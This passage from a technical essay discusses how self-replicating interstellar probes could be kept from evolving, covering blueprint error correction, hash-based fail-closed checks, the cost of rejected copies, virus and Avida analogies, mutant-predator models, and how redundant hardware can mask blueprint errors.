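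Random text can occasionally describe very simple replicators. In the Avida search, 58 out of a billion random 15-instruction programs could replicate, so 100 billion scrambled copies of such a program would include about 5,800 that still worked. Random text is far less likely to describe a working probe. If the probe's reproduction depended on even 1,000 particular bits being right, the chance would be about one in 10³⁰¹, and a machine that smelts metal surely needs many more than 1,000.

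A probe needs its blueprint only when it builds or repairs something, so the decryption that worried Yudkowsky's commenter would take very little computation. The parent should give its offspring an exact copy of the encrypted text. If it instead decrypts the blueprint and encrypts it again, any change made between the two steps will be validly encrypted and become heritable. Corrupted encrypted text decrypts to random instructions, and it would be safer for the parent to detect this before it starts following them with a furnace and cutting tools.

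### Testing the text before building

Freitas and Merkle describe using a checksum, a number the probe calculates from the blueprint, as an activation key. If the number is wrong, the machine halts construction, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. Halting seems best for a durable probe because, after a false alarm, the probe can repair the fault and read the blueprint again, losing only time, whereas self-destruction would destroy a working machine.

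They compare this with *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that deletes up to 15% of the DNA in its working nucleus in each replication cycle and can recognise and remove foreign genes. The parallel is loose because the organism edits its DNA and carries on, whereas the blueprint check has to stop construction if it finds a change.

The check's big advantage over a brittle design is that nobody has to know what any change would do. It blocks a change that deletes a survey program as readily as one that would jam the arm. It also answers the Foresight Institute's objection. Designers can compress the blueprint as much as they like, because the probe never builds the half-inch version. But they have to make the check itself extremely reliable.

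### Sturdy storage for a brittle text

It might seem that a single flipped bit would now end the lineage. But the rule applies only to uncorrected errors, and the probe can correct nearly all errors before the check takes place. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The probe reads several stored copies of the blueprint, each with extra bits for error correction.
2. A decoder uses the extra bits to correct each copy, and the probe takes a majority vote between the copies.
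3. A separate circuit calculates a fingerprint of the result. It uses a hash function, a procedure that reduces a text of any length to a short, fixed number of bits.
4. The probe compares this with the fingerprint of the original blueprint, which its designers calculated at home.
5. If the two match, the probe decrypts the text and builds. If they differ, it builds nothing and goes back to the stored copies.

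Error correction has to be the outermost layer, so that the decoder repairs a flipped bit before decryption can spread the damage. If scrambling were the outermost layer, one flipped bit would ruin the correction bits along with everything else, and the decoder could not repair the damage. The probe should also never replace the stored fingerprint with a newly calculated one, because a fingerprint calculated from an altered text would match that text. Damage to the stored fingerprint does not create this risk, because it only makes the comparison fail.

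The simplest error-correcting code applies the majority vote to single bits. It stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, so the decoder reads 010 as 0. The two valid words differ in three places, and engineers call this number the distance, d. In general a code can correct e errors in a word if

2e + 1 ≤ d

so a distance of 3 corrects one error and a distance of 5 corrects two. Tripling is wasteful, and better codes get more distance from fewer extra bits.

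Ellery and Eiben propose such a scheme for a self-replicating machine on the Moon, with five copies of the machine's genes, modelled on the Space Shuttle's five computers, and several layers of error-correcting code. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* similarly survives extreme radiation with the help of four to ten copies of its genome. For the codes, they point to the standard spacecraft use to send data to Earth, which puts one code inside another. One is a Reed-Solomon code that adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the block. It handles bursts of errors well, because several adjacent flipped bits may count as only one wrong symbol. The other doubles the length of the text. With both codes and five copies, the stored blueprint would be about 11 times as long as the original.

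That is a modest overhead for the protection it gives. The resources needed for correction grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially, according to work that Ellery and Eiben cite. They give 10⁻⁶ errors per bit as typical for spacecraft communications and 10⁻⁹ as routinely achievable, but they would like 10⁻¹⁵ because there might be up to a million machines. A million machines at 10⁻¹⁵ have about the same combined risk for each bit as one machine at 10⁻⁹.

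A galactic mission is much larger than that. At an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit, a trillion-bit blueprint would pick up about 1,000 errors in every copy. At 10⁻¹⁵, about one copy in a thousand would contain an error, so 100 billion replications would produce about 100 million altered blueprints. Correction at this level would still slow evolution a great deal, but Bostrom's runaway replicator could start from a single bad copy. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that their scheme may have slowed evolution without halting it.

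The lunar scheme also has kill switches, which cut off supplies of salt from Earth or of metals from a central mine. Ellery (2022) notes in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* that, of these earlier safeguards, only error correction would suit an interstellar probe, which has no central supplier to cut it off.

### What to store it in

Ellery and Eiben would keep the program in magnetic core memory, which the Apollo and Space Shuttle computers used. Each bit is a small ferrite ring, magnetised in one direction for 0 and the other for 1, and it keeps its value without power. A ring reverses only when the currents in two crossing wires together produce a strong enough field, so a stray current in one wire does not change the bit. The Apollo computer held its fixed programs in a related device, core rope memory, in which the path of a wire through or around each ring determines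 the bit, so changing a program meant weaving a new rope. This is attractive for a blueprint that nobody should rewrite, although the parent would have to weave a rope correctly for every offspring.

Such old technology is attractive because a machine might make it from local material. Ellery and Eiben chose vacuum tubes for logic. These need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, and would avoid the chip factory that Marinko's readers saw as the biggest hurdle. But Ellery and Eiben had not managed to print a working tube, and in 2022 Ellery still reported no printed computing devices.

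Size is the other difficulty. If each ring took up a cubic millimetre, a trillion-bit blueprint with its codes and five copies would fill about 11,000 cubic metres, more than four Olympic swimming pools. A billion-bit blueprint would fit in 11 cubic metres. Designers who use this kind of memory will therefore want to compress the blueprint heavily. But compression creates single bits with large, workable effects, so designers who choose sturdier memory can rely less on the design being brittle by itself.

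### When correction produces the wrong text

Error correction can produce a wrong result with no sign that it is wrong. If a 0 is stored as 000 and two of the bits flip, giving 110, the decoder takes the majority and outputs a 1.

More efficient codes do the same. The Hamming (7,4) code, one of the simplest that Ellery and Eiben discuss, protects four bits of data with three check bits. It has 16 valid words, each with seven neighbours that differ by one bit. The valid words and their neighbours make up 16 × 8 = 128 patterns, which is every pattern that seven bits can form. So a valid word with two flipped bits is always one bit away from a different valid word, and a decoder set to correct errors will change it to that wrong word.

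If one bit in a million flips, a seven-bit word has two errors about once in 50 billion readings. A trillion-bit blueprint contains 250 billion such words, so each reading would produce about five wrong ones. A majority vote among five copies removes these almost completely, because at least three copies would have to be wrong in the same word. At these rates, that would probably not happen once in 100 billion replications.

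This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but common causes are as much of a problem here as they were for tripled circuits. If one faulty decoder processes all five copies, it may make the same mistake in each, and all five will then agree on the wrong text. A bug in the copying program would have the same effect. The probe therefore has to fingerprint the corrected text it is about to use, and should do so on hardware that had no part in the correction.

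### How long should the fingerprint be?

With a good hash function, two texts that differ by a single bit have unrelated fingerprints. An altered text can still match the original's fingerprint by chance, with probability 1 in 2ⁿ for an n-bit fingerprint.

As a deliberately pessimistic case, suppose 100 billion corrupted copies reach the check, one for every replication in the galactic mission. Suppose also that once in a billion trials, the checking hardware fails in a way that permits construction whatever the fingerprint. This rate is only an example, because nobody has measured one for a probe.

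| Fingerprint length | Copies that match by chance | Copies passed in total, with hardware faults |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | about 1.5 million | about 1.5 million |
| 32 bits | about 23 | about 123 |
| 64 bits | about 5 in a billion | about 100 |
| 256 bits | effectively none | about 100 |

The two risks are equal at about 30 bits. Lengthening the fingerprint beyond that hardly reduces the total, and going from 64 bits to 256 makes no practical difference. Improving the hardware tenfold would cut the total from 100 to 10. Designers might as well use 256 bits, since the extra length takes almost no resources, but they should spend their effort on the comparison circuit.

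A simple circuit has fewer ways to fail, and it does not need to be fast. At 100,000 bits a second, it would read a trillion bits in about four months, a small fraction of a 500-year building phase.

The 100 copies that get through would not automatically found 100 evolving lineages. Each offspring carries the altered text together with the original fingerprint, so its own check will compare them again before it builds anything. If its checker works, it has one chance in a billion of making the same mistake. The dangerous case is an error in the part of the blueprint that describes the checker. An offspring built from that text may have a checker that permits everything, and then nothing stops its descendants from accumulating further changes. (A faulty checker might also build faulty checkers from a perfect blueprint, which no fingerprint can detect.)

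Scrambling provides a second barrier. If the stored text is encrypted as a whole and the checker wrongly passes an altered version, the text decrypts to gibberish that doesn't describe a checker or anything else, so the checker's mistake is mostly harmless. The check normally keeps the probe from acting on gibberish.

### Failing closed

Suppose the check ends in a single wire, which carries a voltage when the fingerprints match. If the wire breaks, the probe can't reproduce until it repairs the wire. If the wire touches the power supply, it carries a voltage all the time and the probe will build from any text. Designers should make the check fail closed, so that nearly all faults prevent reproduction.

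Railway engineers have long done this. On many lines, a signal can show clear only while a current in the rails holds a relay in position. If a wire breaks or the power fails, the relay drops and the signal shows stop, so the fault delays trains rather than letting them collide.

The activation key that Freitas and Merkle mention suggests a way to do without the single wire. The designers could encrypt the program that runs the construction machinery, using the original blueprint's fingerprint as the key. The probe would calculate the fingerprint of its current blueprint and try to decrypt the program with that. An altered blueprint gives the wrong key, which leaves the machinery with no program to run. One stuck wire can't bypass this check, because decryption needs all 256 bits of the key to be correct. The probe would have to erase the decrypted program after each build, though, or a leftover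 copy could run without any check.

Using several checkers also helps, but they should all have to agree before construction starts, whereas a majority is enough for other computers. Suppose there are three checkers and each has one chance in a thousand of being stuck at "permit". About 300,000 of the 100 billion corrupted copies get through if a majority can start construction, but only about 100 do if all three must agree. Requiring unanimity also causes more false refusals. If each checker has one chance in a thousand of being stuck at "refuse", a unanimous vote blocks a good blueprint about three times in a thousand, compared with about three times in a million for a majority vote. This is acceptable for the check because the probe can make a repair and try again, while a navigation computer that refuses to act could make the probe miss the star. As before, these figures hold only if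 the checkers fail independently.

A checker stuck at "permit" is hard to notice, because it gives the right answer whenever the blueprint is good. The probe can find such a fault by regularly giving each checker a text with a deliberate error, which a working checker will reject. Any checker that accepts the text should lose its vote until the probe has replaced it.

The probe's other repair systems make this harder because they are designed to keep things running when a part stops responding. If the probe treated the checker like any other component, a checker that kept blocking construction would look like a fault, and the repair system might route the build signal around it, as the Embryonics chip does with a faulty column. Designers therefore have to exempt the check from rerouting. The probe may repair or replace a checker, and it may go on surveying, mining and mending itself in the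 meantime, but every path to construction must include the checker.

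## What rejected copies cost, and how much durable hardware can compensate

If the check rejects too many copies, the probes will not replace themselves, however tough they are. The number rejected depends on how long the blueprint is and how accurately the probe copies it. How much each rejected copy wastes depends on when the probe finds the error.

### The share of clean copies

Let u be the chance that one bit of a copy is still wrong after error correction, and let L be the number of bits. Each bit is right with chance 1 − u, so if errors are independent, the whole copy is right with chance

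Q = (1 − u)^L

This is the clean-copy fraction. When u is very small, Q is almost exactly e^(−U), where e is about 2.718 and U = u × L. U is the error load, the average number of uncorrected errors per copy. For a blueprint of a trillion bits:

| Uncorrected errors per bit (u) | Errors per copy (U) | Clean copies (Q) | Attempts per clean copy (1/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.001 |
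| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 | 0.05 | 20 |

With an average of one error per copy, 37% of copies have none, because some of the others have two or three. Tripling the error rate cuts that share to about 5%. The share depends only on the product of the error rate u and the blueprint length L, so making the blueprint ten times shorter helps as much as copying it ten times more accurately.

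Errors that come in bursts ruin fewer copies than the same number of scattered errors. If each burst flips ten bits and copies have one wrong bit on average, there is one burst for every ten copies, so about 90% of copies are clean.

### Finding the error too late

Suppose the parent builds an offspring with an altered blueprint, and the error comes to light only when the offspring tries to reproduce. The lineage has then lost a whole probe. Let R be the number of offspring each probe attempts, and s the share whose hardware survives long enough to reproduce. On average, each probe leaves R × s × Q offspring that reproduce in turn, and the lineage grows if this number is above 1. Replacing Q with e^(−U) turns the condition into a limit on the error load:

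U < ln(Rs)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If each probe attempts two offspring and 80% of them survive, Rs is 1.6 and U has to stay below 0.47. If engineers then eliminated every hardware failure, Rs would be 2 and the limit would rise only to 0.69. For the trillion-bit blueprint, perfect hardware would let the error rate go up from 4.7 × 10⁻¹³ to 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ per bit, a factor of about 1.5. Better error correction can easily gain a factor of a thousand.

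Building more offspring doesn't help much either. With perfect hardware, ten offspring per probe raise the limit to 2.3 errors per copy, and a hundred raise it to 4.6. A lineage with ten errors per copy would need more than 22,000 surviving offspring from every probe, so durable hardware can't replace accurate copying.

It is still essential, because a probe that attempts two offspring needs s above 0.5 even if it copies perfectly. Durability also protects a young lineage against bad luck. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010), in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, calculate the chance that a growing virus population dies out anyway because its first few members happen to leave no offspring. The same method works for probes. If each probe attempts exactly two offspring and each succeeds with chance p = sQ, a lineage with one founder dies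 out with chance

((1 − p)/p)²

as long as p is above one half. With an error load of 0.3 and s at 0.8, this comes to 47%. With perfect hardware it is 12%. Launching ten founders instead of one also works, since it cuts the 47% to about 0.06%.

### The same limit in viruses

Virologists arrived at this condition through work on lethal mutagenesis, which means giving a patient a drug that raises a virus's mutation rate until the virus dies out. *Theory of lethal mutagenesis for viruses* (Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke, 2007) shows that extinction is certain if every genotype leaves, on average, fewer than one offspring that infects a new cell. *Two sides of the same coin* (Matuszewski, Ormond and colleagues) gives the simplest version of the model, in which average fitness falls as e^(−U) and the virus dies out when U exceeds the logarithm of the greatest number of successful offspring that a virus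 can leave. The probe's limit has the same form, with Rs in place of that number. Extinction therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the mutation rate. A virus with few cells left to infect can tolerate fewer mutations, and so could a late-checking probe that arrives among poor asteroids.

Only harmful mutations count towards the virus's limit. O'Dea and colleagues therefore divide by the share of mutations that do harm, here called f:

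U < ln(Rs)/f

In a brittle blueprint every error is harmful, so f is 1 and the limit on errors per copy is as low as it can be. With Rs at 1.6, a probe could tolerate 0.47 errors per copy, compared with 4.7 if nine errors in ten were harmless. Brittleness therefore greatly reduces the number of errors a probe can tolerate when it checks late. Viruses can tolerate many more. In simulations described in *Lethal mutagenesis viruses and bacteria*, RNA viruses died out at about seven mutations per copy, and organisms with DNA at about half that.

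Experiments have not supported the virus theory very well. In one test, reported by the New York Times (2010), researchers who knew the bacteria-infecting virus T7 well predicted that it would decline under a drug that raises its mutation rate, but after 200 generations it was replicating 90% faster than its ancestors. Matuszewski and colleagues think such failures probably arise because the original theory leaves out beneficial mutations, interactions between mutations, and differences in how harmful mutations are. None of these exists in a brittle lineage, where every error has the same effect, so the simple formula should describe a brittle probe better than it describes a virus. A probe lineage over the limit can't escape as T7 did.

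Brittleness also rules out slow genetic decay. In a small population, the members with the fewest harmful mutations may all die without offspring, leaving the best remaining members with one more mutation than before. This process, called Muller's ratchet, can repeat until the population can no longer replace itself. In a brittle lineage, every reproducing member has the original blueprint, so mutations do not accumulate even over twenty thousand generations.

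### Checking before construction

If the probe checks the blueprint before it builds anything, it only has to copy the blueprint again when a copy is bad. It needs 1/Q attempts on average, and the growth condition becomes Rs > 1, with R slightly lower because copying takes some time and energy.

If the probe copies its blueprint as fast as it checks it, each attempt takes about four months. With an error load of 3, it needs 20 attempts on average to get a clean copy, which takes about six years of a 500-year building phase. A probe that checked only after building would have to build an average of 20 offspring to get one with a clean blueprint.

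Repeated copying has a limit because the average number of attempts, 1/Q, grows exponentially with the error load. At five errors per copy, the attempts take 47 years on average, and at ten they take almost 7,000. Designers can avoid these delays by dividing the blueprint into, say, 1,000 blocks and supplying a fingerprint for each. At ten errors per copy, each block has an average of 0.01 errors, so about 99% of the blocks are right the first time. The probe recopies only the bad blocks, which makes the total work about 1% more than for a single copy. At 256 bits each, the fingerprints take up only 256,000 bits. The probe should still check the complete text before building, in case it has put good blocks in the wrong order.

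Early checking is an advantage because copying the blueprint takes much less work than building the probe. That advantage would shrink if the blueprint were woven into core rope memory, because making a copy would then be a large construction job. The parent would need to test each section while weaving it.

Retrying also helps only if the errors differ between attempts. If the parent's stored original contains an error that the decoder can't correct, every attempt will reproduce it, and the check will reject every copy.

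### Damage in flight and false alarms

The long flight is therefore the most dangerous time for the blueprint. The parent can launch an offspring with a perfect copy, but radiation can then damage that copy over the 500-year flight, and the parent is light years away. An offspring that arrives with an error it can't correct may still work well as a machine, but it will never reproduce.

Let V be the average number of such errors that arise during one flight. The share of blueprints that arrive intact is e^(−V), and the lineage grows if V < ln(Rs). Early checking removes copying errors from the growth condition, but flight errors have the same limit of 0.47 or 0.69. For a trillion bits over 500 years, 0.47 errors per flight is about one uncorrected error per bit every 10¹⁵ years.

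This is a strict requirement, but spare copies could meet it. Suppose the blueprint has a million blocks, each with its own fingerprint, and each copy of a block has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming unreadable during the flight. A probe with a single copy of the blueprint would arrive with about 1,000 unreadable blocks. A probe with five copies would lose a block only if all five versions failed, because it could use the fingerprint to identify any good version that remained. The chance of losing even one block would be about one in a billion. This figure assumes that the copies fail independently, so designers should store them in different parts of the probe, where a single dust impact or failed heater can't ruin them all.

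Durable hardware improves accuracy here because the scrubber has to keep working. Suppose it visits every block once a year and can correct one flipped bit per block. If it breaks down with 400 years of flight left, about 400 times as many blocks will accumulate two flipped bits in that time as if it had kept working. A tougher scrubber can therefore still help a designer who has already made s nearly perfect.

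False alarms do less harm. Even if three checkers must all approve a blueprint, they block only about three good ones in a thousand. If each repair takes a year, this adds an average of about one day per offspring. An alarm that the probe can never clear is worse because it stops the probe from reproducing. If this happened to 1% of probes, Rs would fall from 1.6 to 1.584, which a growing lineage could easily withstand. But the lineage could not survive a design flaw that made every checker reject every blueprint after 400 years.

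### Spares or offspring

Extra copies, scrubbers and spare arms take mass and energy that the parent could have used to build another probe. Thomas Kirkwood's disposable soma theory, proposed in 1977, describes a similar trade-off in animals. It explains ageing as a result of saving energy on the upkeep of the body, or soma. According to *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging*, Kirkwood distinguished the germ line, which passes information to the next generation, from body cells, which do not. Selection should strongly favour accurate copying in the germ line. In body cells, enough accuracy to prevent ageing might be "a luxury our genes do better to forego", because growth and reproduction need the same energy. According to *The hyperfunction theory*, Kirkwood's theory implies that the best level of maintenance is always lower than the level that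 would prevent all damage.

Suppose a parent has enough material for four basic offspring, and extra mass makes each one more likely to survive. The survival figures here are invented:

| Extra mass per offspring | Offspring attempted (R) | Share that survive (s) | Offspring that reproduce (Rs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 2.67 | 0.70 | 1.87 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| 200% | 1.33 | 0.95 | 1.27 |

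The lineage grows fastest with 50% extra mass, even though 30% of the offspring still fail. In general, extra mass speeds growth only if it raises the survival probability, s, by a larger proportion than it raises mass. When s is already 0.8, it can rise by at most 25%, so adding more than 25% to the mass always slows growth.

Some biologists doubt that energy trade-offs explain ageing, because experiments in several species have lengthened life without reducing reproduction. That doubt doesn't affect the probe's budget, which is a matter of arithmetic. But the designers don't have to choose the fastest-growing version, which natural selection would favour. They might prefer the heaviest version in the table because each probe would spend longer surveying, and at 1.27 the lineage would still grow. That version would tolerate fewer flight errors, though, with a limit of 0.24 instead of 0.63.

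Kirkwood's distinction resembles the one between blueprint and machine, and it suggests protecting the blueprint first. If memory is compact, this protection adds little mass, and one blueprint error can waste an entire probe. Designers should therefore make the blueprint extremely safe and give the machine only as much durability as the budget justifies.

### Do tolerant replicators win?

A lineage that grows well alone may still lose to a rival. Yudkowsky's commenter thought an encrypted genome would be a competitive handicap, and there is experimental evidence that mutation-tolerant replicators can displace intolerant ones that replicate faster.

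Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain the effect by calculating a strain's growth rate as its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that are viable. That share is e^(−fU), where U is the average number of mutations per copy and f is the fraction of mutations that are fatal. In their example, strain A copies itself 10% faster than strain B, but 40% of mutations are fatal in A and only 20% in B. A grows faster when there are fewer than about 0.48 mutations per copy, and B grows faster when there are more. Biologists call B's advantage at high mutation rates "survival of the flattest" because they picture fitness as height on a landscape, with A on a tall, narrow peak and B on a low, broad one.

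Wilke, Adami and others tested this in 2001 with the self-copying programs of Avida. They took 40 ancestors and let two populations evolve from each for 1,000 generations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. They then chose 12 pairs in which the low-mutation strain had become at least 50% faster than its partner. In two pairs it was more than ten times as fast. The two strains in each pair competed at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster strain won when mutations were rare, but the slower strain drove it to extinction when mutations were common.

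The slower strains began to outcompete the faster ones at between 0.88 and 3.6 mutations per copy. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* and found that this crossover depended partly on the starting conditions. Each program starts with a random priority for processor time, and the original experiment used the same priorities in every competition between a given pair. When they drew new priorities each time, the average crossover rose from 1.39 to 2.05 mutations per copy. One pair showed no clear pattern, and in another the crossover fell from about 3.5 to 0.5. The effect seems real, but the mutation rate at which it appears is not precise.

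Other work also suggests that tolerance wins only when copying is poor. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes a simulation in which replicators on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in every pairing except one. In that pairing, the steep-peak replicator was already close to the highest mutation rate it could bear. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports that fatal mutations became rarer over time in a population of neural networks with a high mutation rate. Wilke and Adami acknowledged in 2003 that virologists had no clear proof of the effect in real viruses, but *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports that researchers later extended the experiments to viruses that infect bacteria.

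A well-designed probe would copy so accurately that it would be far below these crossovers, and rejected copies would be a negligible handicap. At an uncorrected error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, its error load is 0.001. Suppose a rival has the same error load but tolerates half its errors. If both check late, the rival leaves about 0.05% more offspring per generation. This could compound to a 22,000-fold advantage over 20,000 generations if the two competed for the same material throughout, but the brittle probe could cancel it by building 0.05% more offspring. If the brittle probe checks early, it loses only about three hours of copying per offspring in a 1,000-year generation.

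### A rival that improves

The larger handicap is that the brittle lineage also rejects useful changes, while its rival may get better. If the two populations mixed freely, and one rival probe and its descendants left 3% more offspring per generation than the brittle probes, they would match a brittle population of 100 billion in number after about 860 generations, or 860,000 years. The rival could also gain the ability to take other probes apart for material.

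Two studies of such predators reached different results. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) simulated mutant predators and their prey spreading through a network of stars. Their numbers either rose and fell in cycles or settled down, but large numbers of the original probes survived. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* argues that this simulation treated the predators too much like foxes, which starve when there are no rabbits. A mutant probe can still mine asteroids. The later model therefore lets the mutants grow without prey. With x for the number of original probes and y for the number of mutants, it can be written as

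dx/dt = ax − bxy − mx

dy/dt = gy + cxy + mx

Here a is the growth rate of the original probes, b is the rate at which mutants destroy them, and m is the rate at which they turn into mutants. The mutants grow at rate g by mining and gain a further cxy from predation. Since g is positive, y keeps rising even when no original probes are left to hunt. The original probes start to decline once y passes (a − m)/b, and they never recover. With the paper's sample values, this threshold is about 2 in the model's arbitrary units. Even without new mutations (m = 0), the original probes die out if there are a few mutants at the start.

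Neither equation includes distance, so in both, every mutant can reach every original probe. Wiley's argument that predators can't catch an expanding frontier is a useful correction. He pictures the original mission as a growing disc and a mutant's descendants as a second disc that starts later and therefore stays smaller. A mutant that replicated less often might overtake the frontier in one direction, but not in all directions at once. Wiley concedes, though, that enough separate outbreaks around the home world might enclose the original probes.

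The defence of the brittle blueprint is that no such rival need exist if nobody releases one. The equations support this, because y stays at zero if m and y both start at zero. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* nevertheless advises against a "kill" code that disables a probe when it stops recognising its relatives. If foraging and recognition were linked, one mutation might affect both and produce predators that eat only the original probes, which would stop the population's exponential growth. But the paper treats exponential growth as the goal, even if the growth comes from mutants. The blueprint check has a different purpose, and it compares a text with a fingerprint, so it does not need to recognise relatives.

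Keeping m at zero depends on accurate copying as well as a good checker. Suppose again that the checker wrongly passes one altered copy in a billion, and that the probes copy the text whole. With an error load of 0.001, a mission of 100 billion replications produces about 100 million altered copies, and there is about a 10% chance that any of them pass. With an error load of 3, the probes make 19 bad copies for every good one, and about 1,900 bad copies pass over the same mission. Early checking means each bad copy wastes few resources, but each is another chance for the checker to fail. Scrambling should make nearly all of those that pass useless, though designers would do better to prevent most of them.

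Somebody else could still release probes that can evolve. Yudkowsky's commenter pointed out that the bacteria people use today have no safeguard against evolution and that most cause no trouble. Builders who find this reassuring may well choose the adaptable design, and another civilisation may never have considered whether its probes should be able to evolve. Against such a rival, a brittle lineage has its head start and whatever defences its designers included.

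## How a fault-tolerant machine can hide blueprint errors

A rival that can evolve might also come from inside the brittle lineage. A controller that produces wrong outputs affects a probe in the same way whether radiation damaged it or the blueprint described it wrongly. If the probe can work without that controller, it can reproduce in either case, but when the blueprint is wrong, it also passes the error on. This is called masking, because the machine hides the blueprint error by working in spite of it.

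Masking is most dangerous for designers who have no blueprint check and rely on errors to break the offspring. The examples below assume this approach.

### Three controllers with three descriptions

Suppose three controllers decide when the probe fires its engine to brake at its target star, and a voter follows the majority. The blueprint describes each controller in its own section (A, B and C). While a parent is copying the blueprint, one bit flips in the number in section B that sets the time of the burn. The parent then builds an offspring from the altered copy.

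The offspring has two good controllers and one that would brake a day late. At the star, controllers A and C outvote B, and the probe lands safely. It mines and builds as usual, and all its offspring receive the altered section. If each probe leaves 1.6 offspring that reproduce, and the error does no harm, about 12,000 probes in the 20th generation will carry it.

The error does a little harm, because a probe that carries it has no spare controller. If each working controller has a 99% chance of lasting the crossing, a sound trio fails 0.03% of the time and a carrier's trio fails 2% of the time. This reduces the 20th generation to about 8,000 probes. Selection works against the error, but the handicap is only 2%, whereas a brittle blueprint requires the error to cause total failure.

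The next error in these sections has a one-in-three chance of landing in B, where it usually makes no difference because B is already outvoted. In *A Network Model for the Correlation between Epistasis and Genomic Complexity* (2008), Sanjuán and Nebot simulated a similar situation using a network with two pathways of five steps each. When a step was duplicated, a single mutation there had no effect. A second mutation at that step had an even chance of having no effect either, depending on whether it hit the damaged copy or the intact one. They also note that biologists regard duplicated genes that gradually diverge as a major source of complexity, and section B could diverge in the same way.

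Yeast has many such backups. According to *Power provides protection*, only about a fifth of its genes are essential for growth, and another two fifths can be deleted one at a time with no detectable effect under standard laboratory conditions. *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations* (2003) estimates that duplicate genes compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no effect.

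The three sections might instead describe the circuits that limit replication, and the limit would fail only if two of the three circuits failed. Let p be the chance that copying the blueprint introduces such an error into any one section. The chance that one copy damages two sections at once is about 3p². But later copies inherit a masked error, so the second error can arise in a later generation. After d generations, a probe has a chance of about 3pd of having inherited one error, and its next copy then has a chance of 2p of adding the second, for a combined chance of about 6p²d. At generation 10,000, this is 20,000 times as likely as both errors arising in the same copy. Tripling the circuit still helps, but much less than designers would expect if they assumed that both errors had to arise in the same copy.

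### One description, built three times

Now suppose the blueprint describes the controller once and tells the parent to build it three times. The same flipped bit makes all three controllers brake a day late. Because they agree, voting can't correct the error, and the probe flies past its star without copying the error into any offspring. But if radiation burns out one controller, the other two still outvote it, so the probe tolerates wear as well as before. The design rule is therefore to describe a redundant part once and build every copy from that description.

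The rule still allows designers to store five copies of the whole blueprint, because the decoder combines them into one text before the probe builds anything. By contrast, nothing compares sections A, B and C with one another, and the parent builds a different controller from each.

Designers can extend the rule by using one description for many purposes. In another set of simulations, Sanjuán and Nebot spread ten functions over 10, 7, 5 or 4 nodes of a network. The more functions each node had, the more damage a single mutation did. They note that RNA viruses have similarly compact genomes, with few genes that each do several jobs. A probe could use the same elbow pin in every joint, so an error in the pin's specified width would disable them all. The probe would also need to carry only one type of spare pin.

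The rule doesn't remove all masking, because the instruction to build three controllers is also part of the blueprint. In binary, three is 011, and flipping a single bit can turn it into two, one or seven. If a probe can survive the loss of one controller, it can also survive a blueprint that specifies only two. Designers could store the number in a code where no single flip produces another valid number, but they would then be relying on a check of the blueprint, rather than the machine's failure, to reveal the error.

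### Backups of a different design

If the controller's design contains an unnoticed mistake, such as a clock that resets to zero after 400 years, all three controllers will go wrong at the same time. A probe could guard against this as the Space Shuttle did, with a backup of a different design, but the backup would need its own section of the blueprint. Errors in that section would have no effect as long as the main controllers worked.

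Even a short section of the blueprint can accumulate hidden errors. With 10⁻¹⁵ uncorrected errors per bit copied and 100 billion replications, each bit will flip about 0.0001 times over the mission. That means one hidden error, on average, for every 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters of text) in which an error would do no harm. A backup with a million-bit description would accumulate about 100 hidden errors, each of which could start a line of altered probes.

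Designers can reduce this number by giving the backup regular work that reproduction depends on, such as running the smelter. Many errors in the backup's description would then stop the smelter and end the lineage. But an error in the backup's braking program would stay hidden until the main controllers failed and the probe needed the backup to brake. Without a blueprint check, designers have to give up either some protection against their own mistakes or some of the blueprint's brittleness.

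### Parts that fit loosely

Engineers usually design machines to work with a range of part sizes. Suppose the probe's arm works with any elbow pin between 39.6 and 40.2 millimetres wide, which lets it survive some wear and heat expansion. The blueprint gives the width as 40.00 millimetres, stored as 4,000 hundredths of a millimetre in 12 bits. Of the 12 possible single-bit errors, six produce a pin that still fits, with widths from 39.68 to 40.16 millimetres. Offspring inherit the new width. A later error might widen the socket slightly, making it fit the new pin better. Over many generations, both parts could drift far from their original sizes in steps too small to stop the arm.

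Narrowing the range to a few thousandths of a millimetre would expose these errors, but the arm would then stop working after very little wear. Writing the width in whole millimetres works better. The number 40 takes six bits, and flipping any one of them gives a width of 8, 32, 41, 42, 44 or 56 millimetres, none of which fits. The arm tolerates as much wear as before, but every single-bit error in the width now disables it.

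This works for parts with round dimensions but is harder to apply to a computer program, where a changed instruction may matter only in rare circumstances.

### Damage and mutation in living things

Designers can deliberately separate the two tolerances, but biologists often find them together in evolved systems. According to *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character* (2021), if the same processes protect an organism from its surroundings and from mutations, selection for one kind of protection will also increase the other, but the two kinds can evolve independently if the processes are separate.

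*Plasticity, Evolvability, and Modularity in RNA* (Ancel and Fontana, 2000) studied this with simulated RNA molecules. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, and it folds into a shape when some of the units pair up. Heat keeps disturbing the molecule, so it spends part of its time in shapes other than its most stable one. In the simulations, populations of about 1,000 molecules, each 76 units long, evolved towards a target shape. In one version, only each molecule's most stable shape counted. In the other, every shape counted in proportion to the time the molecule spent in it, so selection favoured molecules that kept their shape in the heat.

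They then compared sequences that shared the same most stable shape, and measured what share of single-unit changes left that shape intact:

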